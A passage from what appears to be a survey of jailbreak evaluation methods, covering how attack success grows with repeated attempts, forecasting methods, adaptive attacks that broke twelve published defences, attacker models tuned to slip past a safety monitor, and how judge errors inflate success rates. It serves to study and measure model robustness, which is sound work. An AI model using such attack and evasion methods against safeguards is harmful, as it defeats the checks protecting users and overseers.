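The results also call for caution because all the models were small and most of the experiments added random noise to the model's internal representation of the request, which requires access to the model itself. However, a check with ordinary changes to the text supported the same structure. In a human audit of 500 outputs, only 14% of those that the main judge had flagged on the smaller Qwen model were harmful, and such false positives accumulate as N grows. The evidence for a drifting exponent is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular success rate in the paper.

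### Does the curve turn exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, found that the unbroken share can fall even faster under a strong attack. They describe it with an extra exponential factor:

1 − ASR@N ≈ C · N^(−ν) · e^(−μN)

The constant μ depends on the safest request. If some requests have success rates arbitrarily close to zero, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of success, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With μ = 0.001, the exponential factor is 0.37 after 1,000 attempts and about 0.00005 after 10,000.

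Halder and colleagues attribute the change to how strong the attack is relative to the model's safety training. Under attack, the curve for Llama-3.2-3B clearly deviated from a power law, while the curve for a stronger model, which they call GPT-Turbo-4.5, stayed close to one.

Biroli offers a simpler explanation. A test set has a limited number of requests, and one of them is the hardest. Once all the others have broken, the unbroken share depends on that request alone and must fall exponentially. To check this, he drew random subsets of different sizes from his 400 requests. In larger subsets, the exponential fall began later, as he expected.

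His check does not rule out a real minimum in the models that Halder and colleagues tested, because he used different models and a different attack. Repeating their experiment with many more requests would help settle the question. Until then, a developer should not assume that an exponential fall in a test of a few hundred requests also applies to other requests, some of which may be much harder to break.

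### When one Beta distribution does not fit

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, applied a Beta forecast to models protected by a defence, using 100 requests with 100 attempts each. So many requests produced no success that they added a separate group for requests that never succeed. The curve still underestimated the success rate at 100 attempts in the data it was fitted to. It gave 55.3% instead of the measured 67.0% on Llama-3.1-8B, and 18.9% instead of 22.0% and 9.3% instead of 15.0% on two other models.

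The forecast success rate for 1,000 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B was 64.5%, lower than the rate the attack had already reached with 100. Zhang and colleagues say the forecast was too low because a single Beta distribution could not represent both the requests that broke on nearly every attempt and the long tail of requests that rarely broke. They drew no conclusions about more than 100 attempts.

Zhang and colleagues did not test SABER directly. They used a different fitting method, and their extra group limits how high success can go, while SABER assumes that every request eventually succeeds. The anchored formula would also have started from the measured 67.0%, but its slope would still have come from a distribution that did not fit.

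The starting point can be unreliable too. In one of these tests, on Gemma-2-9B, only 0.22% of attempts succeeded, or about 22 in 10,000, and those successes were spread over 15 requests. When the researchers repeated the test with a different random seed and different hardware, the success rate per attempt hardly changed, but only eight requests had at least one successful attempt. ASR@100 is therefore noisiest for the most robust models.

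### Repeating a query or changing it

An attacker with 1,000 attempts can send 1,000 different queries or repeat one query 1,000 times. Biroli reports that Hughes and colleagues found no gain in efficiency from sampling several outputs per query. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) reports large gains from repetition.

The mathematics helps to reconcile these results. Suppose the attacker writes v queries for a request and samples k outputs from each, so that N = v · k. The chance that every attempt fails is

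[average over queries of (1 − p(x))^k]^v

The table applies this formula to one request with 1,000 attempts. The average elicitation probability is 0.5% in both columns.

| Use of 1,000 attempts | Every query works 0.5% of the time | One query in 100 works half the time, the rest never |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 queries, one output each | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 100 queries, ten outputs each | 99.3% | 63% |
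| One query, 1,000 outputs | 99.3% | 1% |

For a fixed number of attempts, trying new queries from the same source works better on average than repeating one if the queries differ in effectiveness, because an attacker who repeats a useless query wastes every attempt. If all the queries are equally effective, it makes no difference how the attacker divides the attempts between new queries and repeats.

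In Zhang and colleagues' results, repeating a request helps, but varying it helps more. On Llama-3.1-8B without a defence, sending each of 100 requests 100 times unchanged broke 52 of them, and a single attempt at each would break far fewer. Using 100 paraphrases of each request broke 69, and using 100 random variations broke 89. In a test by Beyer and colleagues on the same model, repeating the unaltered request broke 46% of requests with 50 outputs and 65% with 1,000. Their optimized queries broke 84% with 50 outputs.

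The argument for repetition is mainly that it saves computing. Beyer and colleagues studied attacks that improve a query step by step, and one step took between 35 and 392 times as much computing as sampling one more output. Moving some of the computing from optimization to sampling raised success by up to 37 percentage points without increasing the total. Biroli similarly concludes that repetition has no advantage if a new query takes no more computing than another output, but that if another output takes less, it is worth sampling several from each query until the returns diminish.

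Beyer and colleagues also found that in most of the attacks they tested, optimization did little to make the queries more effective. Some of the success that earlier papers credited to better queries may therefore have come from the extra attempts. Repetition can also change which model looks safer. Under one attack, with one output per request, Gemma 3 1B gave a harmful answer to 20% of requests and Llama 3.1 8B gave one to 37%. With 50 outputs per request, the rates were 87% for Gemma and 79% for Llama.

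A developer also needs several outputs from each query to find out how reliable the best query is. With only one output per query, the two very different sets in the table have the same ASR@1000.

Repetition is informative only if the outputs can differ. Zhang and colleagues found that one of their early experiments had sent the same query 100 times to a model at temperature 0. The outputs differed only because of small numerical effects in the server, so the test was effectively a single attempt. They recommend reporting the number of distinct outputs as a share of all attempts, but warn that a defence that always returns the same refusal also lowers this share.

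### How far the curve can be extended

For any N up to the number of recorded attempts, a tester does not need a forecast. If s of the N₀ recorded attempts at a request succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N of them includes at least one success is

1 − C(N₀ − s, N) / C(N₀, N)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With three successes in 100 recorded attempts, for example, ten attempts would include a success 27% of the time. Averaging this over the requests gives ASR@N without any assumption about the distribution of success rates.

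Forecasts are best supported up to about ten times the number of recorded attempts, with the same attack, model, judge and set of requests. SABER's average error of less than two points comes from this range. Before relying on such a forecast, a developer can check whether the fitted curve reproduces the success rates already measured at 10, 30 and 100 attempts. This check would have exposed the failure that Zhang and colleagues found, but passing it would not prove that the curve keeps its shape beyond the recorded attempts.

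The main evidence on forecasting to a hundred times as many attempts comes from Biroli's two small models, where the Beta forecast of the unbroken share was off by a factor of up to two. None of the experiments described here supports a forecast from 100 attempts to a million. A developer could report one forecast with a fixed exponent, one with a rising exponent, and one in which some requests never break. Feng and colleagues' formula for a confidence interval covers only the sampling error in α, not the chance that the exponent changes or that a Beta is the wrong shape.

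A forecast also applies only to the requests tested. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe the chosen set and may change with a different one. In a set with many mild requests, the overall success rate could rise steeply with the number of attempts, while the severe requests that most worry a developer still fail after many more attempts.

Even a good forecast of the average across requests doesn't show whether attempts at a particular request will succeed. If 100 attempts at a severe request all fail, the success rate per attempt could still be about 3%, in which case at least one of 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The rate could also be so low that all 1,000 would probably fail. The developer would need to make more attempts at that request to find out which is closer to the truth.

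## Why an attacker who searches can beat the sampled maximum

The forecasts for single queries and for repeated attempts both assume that attackers will send the same kinds of queries as the tester did, but more of them. Jones and colleagues build this assumption into their method and consider only "non-adaptive adversaries" in their misuse experiments.

Jones and colleagues had a good reason to simplify by studying the effect of scale on its own. A test can miss a failure because people send different queries after release or because they send far more of them, and better test queries would fix only the first problem. The researchers also hope that for many kinds of risk, past queries will resemble future ones. A developer could then take its test queries from earlier usage or from a beta test, in which a small group uses the model before general release. They concede in a footnote that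 a beta test does not account for changes over time, and they leave adaptive attackers and new uses of the model to later work.

Angell and colleagues note that the forecast needs the distribution of inputs after deployment. No developer has that before release. Records of past usage are probably a fair substitute when estimating how often a model flatters ordinary users, whose questions change slowly. They are a poor substitute when forecasting jailbreaks, because an attacker's queries depend on the model. Someone whose usual jailbreak fails on a new model will try something else, and the developer can't tell from the old model's logs what that will be.

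### Drawing and searching

A non-adaptive attacker takes independent draws from one distribution, and the share of strong queries in it fixes the chance of finding one in n draws. An adaptive attacker chooses each query in the light of the earlier ones:

xᵢ₊₁ ~ g(x | x₁, o₁, …, xᵢ, oᵢ)

Here g is the attacker's rule for writing the next query, and o₁ to oᵢ are the answers so far. The share of strong queries can rise as the attack goes on, so the formula for independent draws no longer gives the chance of finding one.

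Suppose a model refuses every harmful request unless the query contains a secret phrase of eight words, each from a list of 10,000, in which case it always complies. There are 10³² possible phrases. A tester who had sampled a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly not have found the right one. The sampled maximum would stay near zero, and so would a forecast based on it, because the tester can't learn how the model responds to the phrase from queries without it. An attacker who learned the phrase, perhaps from someone who had worked on the model, would succeed every time.

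Whether an attacker could find the phrase by searching depends on whether the model's answers reveal that a guess is partly correct. If each correct word made the answer noticeably more compliant, the attacker could work out the phrase one word at a time, in at most 8 × 10,000 = 80,000 queries. If the answers stayed exactly the same until all eight words were right, searching would be hardly better than guessing.

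With a real model, an attacker who sees only whether each query worked learns little per attempt when success is rare. If one query works once in 10,000 attempts and another works twice in 10,000, the attacker would need about 120,000 outputs from each before the difference in success rates was twice its standard error. An attacker learns more from an answer that begins to help and then stops than from a flat refusal, so the advantage of searching probably varies a lot between models.

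### A few skilled attackers

The sampled maximum can be too low even if nobody adapts. Suppose that 1% of queries come from skilled attackers, that one in 1,000 of those queries works at least half the time, and that nobody else's queries work that often. Then one query in 100,000 is this effective. About 99 in 100 tests of 1,000 queries from this mixture would contain no such query, while a deployment of a million queries would contain about ten.

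The test and the deployment have the same distribution here, as Jones and colleagues assume, yet the forecast would probably be too low. Schwarzer and Niekum derive a general version of this problem. They split the error of the Gumbel-tail forecast into noise, an effect of the tail's curvature, and a third part that appears when the deployment contains a rare kind of query and the test does not. Noise and curvature can raise or lower the forecast, but the third part always lowers it.

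They also prove that a very small difference between the test and deployment distributions can produce an arbitrarily large gap between their extremes if the deployment is large enough. Suppose a developer's test queries match real traffic except that one real query in 10,000 comes from a skilled attacker. The average rate of harmful answers can differ by at most 0.01 percentage points, too little for an ordinary check to detect, but a million real queries would include about 100 from skilled attackers. A developer therefore can't validate a source of test queries by showing that it reproduces average behaviour.

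In the example with 1% skilled attackers, the developer would do much better to test the skilled attackers' queries separately. A sample of 3,000 skilled queries has a 95% chance of containing a strong one, while a sample from the mixture would have to be 100 times as large for the same chance. The extrapolation is also shorter, because a million deployment queries include only 10,000 skilled ones. That is ten times as many as in a test of 1,000, well within the range that Jones and colleagues tested.

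The developer would have to guess what share of attackers are skilled, but a wrong guess may not change the forecast much. If the share were 5% instead of 1%, the forecast would have to cover 50,000 skilled queries instead of 10,000. In the worked example for the Gumbel-tail method, a tenfold increase from 100,000 queries to a million only doubled the highest elicitation probability.

Finding testers whose queries are as good as the best attackers' is harder. A test source, such as the single query-writing model that Jones and colleagues used, may never produce the strong kind of query. The developer is then in the same position as the tester who tries to draw the secret phrase, and a larger sample will not help.

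### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) compared fixed attacks with adaptive ones on 12 published defences. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks and others to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The table gives the results when attackers could adapt to each defence.

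| Kind of defence | Number | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | 3 | above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| Separate detectors | 4 | 71% for one, above 90% for the others |
| Checks that rely on a secret | 2 | 95% for one, and a bypass in every case for the other |

The adaptive attacks succeeded far more often than fixed ones. A standard set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the defences that add instructions to the prompt. For one of the trained models, the reported attack success rate was 2%, and adaptive attacks raised it to 96%. More than 500 people also took part in an online contest to break the defences, and they succeeded in every scenario that Nasr and colleagues evaluated. The researchers checked by hand that the automated attacks did not merely exploit the scoring,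 so mistakes by an automatic judge are unlikely to explain the results.

These results are strong evidence that a fixed set of queries can be a poor guide to what attackers will send, but weaker evidence about the sampled maximum itself. The near-zero rates came from fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches. Nobody had estimated elicitation probabilities and extrapolated them, which might have produced a forecast higher than the reported rates. Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard that would be, so they gave attackers large computing budgets and, in some tests, more information than an ordinary customer would have.

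Against one of the two defences that rely on a secret, an automated attacker succeeded 76% of the time when it knew nothing about the defence and 95% of the time when it knew fully how the defence worked. Most of the success in this case therefore did not depend on inside information.

An attacker needs to find a strong attack only once and can then reuse it. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), of the research organisation FAR.AI, report in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that direct harmful requests to that model succeeded 0.3% of the time, while one fixed attack succeeded up to 99.4% of the time.

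Some researchers still leave out adaptive attackers. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which evaluates jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal state, assumes an attacker who submits published jailbreaks without optimizing them against the detector, though it acknowledges that adaptive attacks are a stronger threat. This assumption suits its purpose, which is to see whether detectors have gaps even under public attacks. A detector that misses those attacks would also miss them when a better attacker used them. The same reasoning applies to a sampled maximum. Attackers can do at least as well as any query in the test by finding or copying it, so if one really works 40% of the time, they can succeed at least that often. But a best query that works 0.1% of the time is reassuring only about attackers who are no better than the sampler.

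### Is it the feedback or the number of attempts?

An adaptive attack usually involves many attempts, and even an attacker who learns nothing from earlier attempts is more likely to succeed with more of them. The results of Nasr and colleagues do not show how much of the increase came from learning and how much from making more attempts. To separate the two, a tester has to compare an adaptive attacker with one who makes the same number of independent attempts.

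Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared an adaptive attacker with independent repeated attempts on 100 harmful requests related to cyberattacks. The attacker, a model, had up to ten turns to get each request past a monitor and obtain a harmful answer. After each turn it received its history, including whether the attempt had got past the monitor and whether the answer was harmful. The researchers ran 20 separate attacks on each request and used the share that succeeded on the first turn to estimate how often independent repeats of that turn would succeed. If four of the 20 succeeded, for example, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed 89% of the time. Summed over the 100 requests, the estimated success of independent attempts was higher than the adaptive attacker's at every number of turns above one. Like the simple method that SABER improves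 on, this estimate tends to be too low, so repetition's true advantage was probably larger.

The researchers then showed the attacker three random successes and failures from other attacks on earlier turns, which put the adaptive version ahead by a negligible margin. They got a clearer improvement by using an automated search to rewrite the attacker model's instructions, which raised its first-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. With the better instructions, repeating the first turn still beat adapting over several turns.

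This is good evidence that feedback does not always help an attacker, and it counts against the idea that any adaptive attacker will beat a sampler. But it comes from one prompted attacker model with a short history, and a first-turn success rate of 20% leaves less room for improvement than a rate of one in 10,000 would. A person who spends a week on one model may learn things that an attacker model does not learn in ten turns.

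The gain from 20% to 26% also shows that an attacker can learn between attacks. When a search improves the instructions, it changes the distribution of every later query. The attacker can then draw independently from that better distribution, and each draw will look non-adaptive. Calling an attacker "non-adaptive" is therefore not very informative unless the label also covers how the attacker arrived at the method.

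A possible example comes from the tests of SABER, in which Feng and colleagues used one attacker model trained against Llama 3 8B. Within 1,000 attempts, it broke 99% to 100% of requests on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the judge, but only 72% to 75% on GPT-4.1-mini. Random changes to the request, which involve no training, broke 88% on Llama and 89% on GPT-4.1-mini according to one judge, and 98% and 93% according to the other. The trained attacker's larger gap between the two models may come from what it learned on Llama 3.1's predecessor, although the experiment was not designed to test this.

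### Searching has its own errors

Instead of sampling, a developer could search for the worst query directly, by optimizing the wording of queries or by further training the model to bring out the behaviour. Jones and colleagues object that a search may find a failure too rare ever to come up in practice. It may also miss a real one because it explores the wrong kind of input or settles on a suboptimal solution.

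The secret phrase could cause a false alarm. A tester with access to the model's weights might recover the phrase and report that the model complies every time. Unless the phrase leaked or an attacker could learn it some other way, the developer would be delaying a release over a query that nobody will send.

Automated search also often misses attacks that work. On a selected subset of the scenarios and defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded every time. Pooling the efforts of everyone who tried favours the humans, but a developer who relied on the automated search would still have overlooked real weaknesses.

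This reply justifies measuring a sampled maximum alongside a search, but not treating the sampled maximum as a good proxy for the best jailbreak. The tester can also reduce the risk of a false alarm by searching with only the access and money that a real attacker would have. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) takes this approach and estimates the cost of reliably jailbreaking a model. In July 2026, the estimates differed more than a hundredfold among four leading models. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in the test, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000.

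A developer can compare a cost like this with what attackers are likely to spend, which is hard to do with an elicitation probability. But a more inventive attacker might find a cheaper method, so the estimate still depends on the skill of the testers.

### Sampling whole attacks

The mathematics of repeated sampling allows a single draw to include many queries. Feng and colleagues define an attempt as one run of an attacker, a target model and a judge, and they assume that each attempt samples all three afresh. This definition allows the attacker to adapt within an attempt, so a tester could count a whole conversation, or a search of 50 queries, as one attempt and record whether it succeeded. As long as attempts do not share information, they are independent, and the formulas for ASR@N still apply.

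The same idea could fix the forecast of the worst query. The tester would run 1,000 adaptive attacks of 50 queries each, take the best query from each attack, and sample 100 new outputs from it, because the query may have looked best through luck. Each attack would then have one elicitation probability, and the tester could fit the Gumbel-tail line to the ten highest. This would take about 150,000 outputs per request, compared with 100,000 for a test of 1,000 single queries with 100 outputs each. A million deployment queries would correspond to 20,000 attacks of this length, so the forecast would extrapolate only twentyfold.

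This reply does the most to restore the proxy, because the question becomes whether attackers adapt better than the sampled attacker, not whether they adapt at all. But the accuracy of the resulting forecasts is unknown. Jones and colleagues tested their method on single queries, and Feng and colleagues do not describe any of their three attackers as using the target's answers to choose its next query. SABER's average error of 1.66 points therefore can't be assumed to hold for longer adaptive attacks.

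Real attacks also depend on one another. If 1,000 people copy the same method, a forecast that treats their attacks as independent will overstate the chance that at least one succeeds. If they build on one another's partial successes, they are in effect running one very long search, which could beat any number of short ones. A tester can imitate some of this by letting the sampled attackers share results, as the Google researchers did, but a group of attackers that shares everything counts as only one draw.

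The sampler also has to be able to produce the methods that attackers will invent. If it can produce only ten kinds of trick, the forecast covers only those ten and doesn't estimate how well an eleventh, invented after release, would work.

### Learning from live traffic

After release, a developer can update the forecast with real queries, as Jones and colleagues propose, and use it to judge how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk. They argue that this also makes the forecast less vulnerable to distribution shift. An adaptive search may also be detectable before it succeeds, because the highest elicitation probability may rise as the attacker improves a query step by step on the live model.

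Sampling 100 outputs from every query takes a lot of compute. Suppose the model with 1% skilled attackers receives a million queries a day, of which ten are strong. The developer would have to sample 100 million outputs a day. If the developer checked a random 1% of queries instead, it would take ten days on average to catch the first strong one, and by then attackers would have sent about 100 of them. A filter that used little compute to pick out suspicious queries would shorten the delay, as long as it didn't miss the same unusual queries that the original test missed.

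Samples of real traffic can also help correct the model. In a version of the password experiment where the test used only the mildest prompts, Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model on samples from both the test and the deployment sources. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 59, nearly as much as when there was no shift. They needed examples of the deployment queries, but no theory of how those queries differed from the test. Real attackers would respond to the retrained model, though, so the samples would start going out of date again.

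Live traffic restores the proxy best against gradual change, such as a growing share of skilled users or a popular jailbreak that people keep modifying. It gives no advance warning of an attacker who arrives with a finished method. Someone who already knows the secret phrase needs only one query, and someone who develops a jailbreak on a similar model they run themselves can do all the searching without the developer seeing it. If the developer has released its own model's weights, attackers can search on that model unseen too.

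## When a counted success is not a real one

All these estimates depend on a judge to decide which outputs are harmful. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 1,000, and a model that never gives a harmful answer responds to each request 1,000 times. The chance that a given request gets at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.001)^1,000 ≈ 63%

A tester who counts a request as broken after a single counted success would report an ASR@1000 of 63% for a perfectly safe model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* gives a similar example, in which a 1% error rate leads to 39.5% of requests being marked as broken after 50 attempts.

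Missed successes do not build up in this way. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human labels for 600 jailbreak attempts and found that it missed 23.6% of the real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. If a request produces five harmful answers and the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that such a judge misses all five is below one in 1,000.

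The 63% estimate depends on false alarms being spread evenly across requests. If most of them fall on a few requests, the judge will wrongly mark fewer requests as broken. The judge's error rate also depends on what the model writes. A judge rarely mistakes a flat refusal for a success, so the 2.3% rate, which comes from jailbreak attempts, is probably too high for a model that refuses plainly.

The judge can make at most about one false alarm per 20,000 harmless outputs if fewer than 5% of requests are to be wrongly counted as broken after 1,000 attempts each. Confirming a rate that low would take about 60,000 harmless outputs with no false alarms. The human-labelled sets described below contain only 330 to 6,642 outputs.

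Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their judge is a potential source of error. They sampled 3.13 million outputs from each model, and on Llama-3.1-8B the judge flagged at least one output for 74.0% of the requests. About 420 false alarms scattered at random, or one in every 7,400 outputs, would be enough to produce that figure, so it is less reliable than it looks.

The results for the other models limit how much false alarms can explain. On Olmo-3-7B, the same judge flagged an output for only 17.9% of requests. If false alarms were equally common on both models, they could account for at most 17.9% of requests on Llama too. But hedged answers may be harder to judge than outright refusals, so false alarms may not be equally common.

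### How often a flag is right

*Agentic Security* (2026) describes a red-teaming tool that reported a large number of successful jailbreaks. Most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase, and the tool had searched for that phrase. If a judge catches a share a of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share b of harmless ones, and a share π of all outputs is harmful, then the share of flags that are right is

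a · π / (a · π + b · (1 − π))

With the error rates that Timm and colleagues measured, 97% of a judge's flags are correct when half of the outputs are harmful. That share falls to 25% when one output in 100 is harmful, and to 3% when one in 1,000 is. A judge can therefore do well in a validation test with many harmful outputs, yet almost all of its flags can be wrong on a model that rarely fails.

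A tester can try to correct a measured rate r for these errors by computing (r − b)/(a − b). With the same error rates, a measured 3% becomes 0.9%. If the true false-alarm rate were 1% instead of 2.3%, the corrected rate would be 2.7%, and if the false-alarm rate were 3%, the corrected rate would be zero. The correction works for common behaviour but gives very little information when the measured rate is close to the false-alarm rate.

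*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled outputs. The best judge agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of one set and 95.2% of the other, with false-alarm rates of 5.8% and 3.9%. On the set that was harder because it left out refusals, only 64.7% of the flags from another widely used judge were correct.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) ran several attacks on four open models, kept only the outputs that one automatic judge had flagged, and had people label 6,642 of them. The labellers found 1,437 (22%) harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless outputs.) Four other judges did little better than guessing on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs.

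The selection removed all the easy refusals, so these results do not mean that judges guess on ordinary outputs. But a tester who counts any success relies on the kind of output that remained. Angell and colleagues used the same judge that made the selection. Many of the outputs came from attacks that distort the text, so the 22% may not apply to plainly worded requests.

False alarms can also change which attack looks strongest. In one comparison by Schwinn and colleagues, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported success rate and the lowest corrected one. They corrected each rate by multiplying it by the share of flags that were right. This lowers the rate too much when requests have many flagged outputs, since only one of those has to be real for the attack to succeed.

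They recommend collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flag independently has a 22% chance of being right, there is an over 91% chance that at least one of ten is real. But flags on the same request often share a cause, so all ten may be wrong for the same reason. A person who reads the ten outputs can usually tell whether any of them is a real success.

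### Why the highest measured rate is too high

Even with a perfect judge, the highest rate in a test tends to be an overestimate. Suppose 10,000 queries all have a true elicitation probability of 1%, and the tester samples 100 outputs from each. Each query has about a 0.05% chance of producing six or more harmful outputs, so about five of the 10,000 will do so. The highest measured rate will be 6% or 7% in about nine tests out of ten, even though every query's true probability is 1%.

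The remedy is to set aside the outputs that put the top queries in the lead and sample new outputs from those queries. Sampling 1,000 new outputs from each of the top ten adds only 1% to the million already sampled. The new estimates would be close to 1%, each with a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

The tester has to exclude the old outputs from the new estimate. A query with seven harmful outputs in the first 100 and ten in the next 1,000 has a combined rate of 1.5%, compared with a true rate of 1%. Picking the highest of the ten new estimates would also bring back some of the bias, about half a percentage point in this example. The tester therefore needs another fresh batch of outputs from the selected query before reporting its rate.

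Luck can inflate all ten of the points used in a Gumbel-tail forecast, not just the highest. A tester could retest the top 100 queries instead of the top ten, because some of the strongest queries may have missed the top ten by chance in the first round.

Timm and colleagues retested their leading attacks on fresh requests in stages. An attack had to work on at least four of eight requests in a domain to reach the second stage, and on at least 12 of 24 new ones to reach the third. It counted as a universal jailbreak only if it then worked on 75% of all 72 requests in the domain. An attack with a true success rate of 30% has a 19% chance of passing the first stage by luck, but a 3% chance of passing the second.

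Retesting the top queries on fresh outputs corrects for luck, but not for a judge that consistently mislabels the answers to one query. If the model responds to a query with harmless text that the judge labels harmful, that query will rank at the top again in every round. Retesting therefore has to include having people read some of the top queries' outputs.

### When the judge decides the ranking

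*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an October 2026 study, tested eight attacks on three small open models with 50 harmful requests and three ways of counting success. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. A trained classifier scores how risky an answer is. In the third method, a larger model, Qwen3-30B, grades whether the answer refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives success rates for three of the attacks and the average of all eight.

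| Attack | Keyword matching | Classifier | Qwen3 grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenarios | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Average of eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Keyword matching and the classifier both ranked translation first, but the Qwen3 grader ranked it last. On one model, 31 of 50 selected answers to translated requests only translated the request back into English. These answers contained no refusal but gave no help. The classifier found no successes for the fictional scenarios, so it was not simply more lenient than the grader.

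The number and arrangement of attempts also changed the ranking. On the same model, an attack that rewrites the request led the fictional scenarios 64% to 32% when it had five separate searches and the scenarios had one answer per request. When it had one search and the scenarios had five answers per request, it trailed 16% to 66%.

The study tested repeated sampling without an attack by giving Llama 2 7B each of the 50 requests 100 times in its original wording, at temperature 0.8. With a single answer per request, none of the three methods had found any successes. With 100 answers, the success rate was 100% by keyword matching, 80% by the classifier and 50% by the Qwen3 grader. In an informal manual check, it was about 42%.

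Some of the answers were incoherent text with a few words from the request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* therefore leaves open whether the extra successes come from harmful behaviour that training had only made less likely, or from repeated sampling producing more incoherent outputs that pass the judge. It takes the 42% and 50% as a hint that suppressed behaviour plays a relevant role.

That reading seems reasonable, because a rise from zero to 42% is too large to dismiss as noise. But the manual check relied on one person's judgement, and the model is old and small. Several people could settle the question for a given model by labelling a random sample of the flagged outputs without seeing the judge's scores.

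### Any success or every success

In *The Great Pretender*, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) propose a stricter standard than usual, counting an attack as successful only if the judge finds the response harmful on all k repeats. This is similar to pass^k for AI agents. If each repeat succeeds independently with probability p, the attack meets this standard with probability p^k. The table compares requiring success on all ten repeats with requiring at least one success in ten.

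| Success rate per repeat | At least one success in ten | Ten successes in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | practically zero |
| 10% | 65% | practically zero |
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 90% | practically 100% | 35% |
| 99% | practically 100% | 90% |

Each standard suits a different kind of attacker, but both discard the number of successes, so a tester who wants to estimate the elicitation probability should use neither. The lenient standard scores a query that works nine times in ten the same as one that works once in ten, and the strict standard scores it the same as one that never works.

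Judge errors also affect the two standards in opposite ways. Requiring ten harmful verdicts in a row removes nearly all random false alarms. But Timm and colleagues' judge misses 23.6% of harmful answers, and if those misses are independent, a jailbreak that works every time has only a 7% chance of getting all ten verdicts.

Monteuuis and colleagues tested four attacks on five open models. Using ten repeats instead of one lowered the success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points across 11 combinations of attack, model and judge. For one attack, the rate fell from 96% to 80%. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same.

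The whole decline came from randomness in the judge. With the judge's temperature at 0, the success rate was the same after ten repeats as after one. If the model had written a new answer for each repeat, the rate would normally have fallen even with a consistent judge, because some queries work only part of the time. The experiment therefore seems to measure how often the judge's verdict on the same answer changes, not how reliably a query works.

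One attack's success rate over ten repeats was 86% with the judge's temperature at 0 and 32% with it at 1. The paper's introduction describes the effect of raising the temperature as an increase, which contradicts its results. Some comparisons used only ten prompts, so a single changed verdict moved the rate by ten points. A tester can avoid random variation in the judge's verdicts by setting its temperature to 0, but the judge can still repeat the same wrong verdict.

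### Keywords and fixed sentences

In their misuse forecasts, Jones and colleagues used a fixed sentence or a key term instead of a general judge. One of their measures, the probability of the key term given the words before it, assumes an attacker can write the beginning of the model's answer.

Checking whether the term appears anywhere in the output can miss a correct answer that uses a synonym. It can also count a wrong answer that includes the term, or a refusal that mentions it as a warning. Removing queries that contained the term stopped the model from simply repeating it, but did not rule out these other errors.

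The fixed sentence has a very low false-alarm rate but misses almost every correct answer that is worded differently. If there were a million equally likely ways to word a correct answer, the chance of getting one particular wording would be a millionth of the chance of getting a correct answer in any wording. This would matter little if the forecast only had to rank the queries, but it matters more for the Gumbel-tail method, which assumes that −ln p falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in queries.

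Suppose that for correct answers in any wording, −ln p falls by a third each time, from 6.91 to 4.61 to 3.07. If the fixed sentence is always a million times less likely, its values are 13.8 higher, at 20.7, 18.4 and 16.9, and they fall by only 11% and then 8%. If one measure follows the power law exactly, the other cannot, so a good forecast for the fixed sentence is only weak evidence that the same method will work for harmful answers in general.

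### Whether the answer is any use

Many judges reward an answer for sounding helpful. The Qwen3 grader rates answers on how convincing and specific they are, so a detailed but wrong answer can score highly. Human labels often have the same limitation. Schwinn and colleagues told their labellers to rate compliance, so a malicious program that would not run could still count as harmful. Timm and colleagues required specific, relevant and usable detail, but acknowledge that they did not directly assess whether the answers were accurate or how much they would help an attacker.

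Accuracy is hard to check for dangerous requests, because it takes expertise and sometimes an experiment. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided the problem by using harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics. They made models refuse these questions, jailbroke them, and graded the answers. The jailbreak tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that it loses:

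(original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / original accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's original accuracy that it loses when jailbroken, with the jailbroken accuracy measured only on questions the model did not refuse. If accuracy falls from 90% to 63%, the tax is 30%. Some attacks barely reduced accuracy, while others got past the refusals but reduced accuracy in mathematics by up to 92%. Larger models also lost accuracy in these tests.

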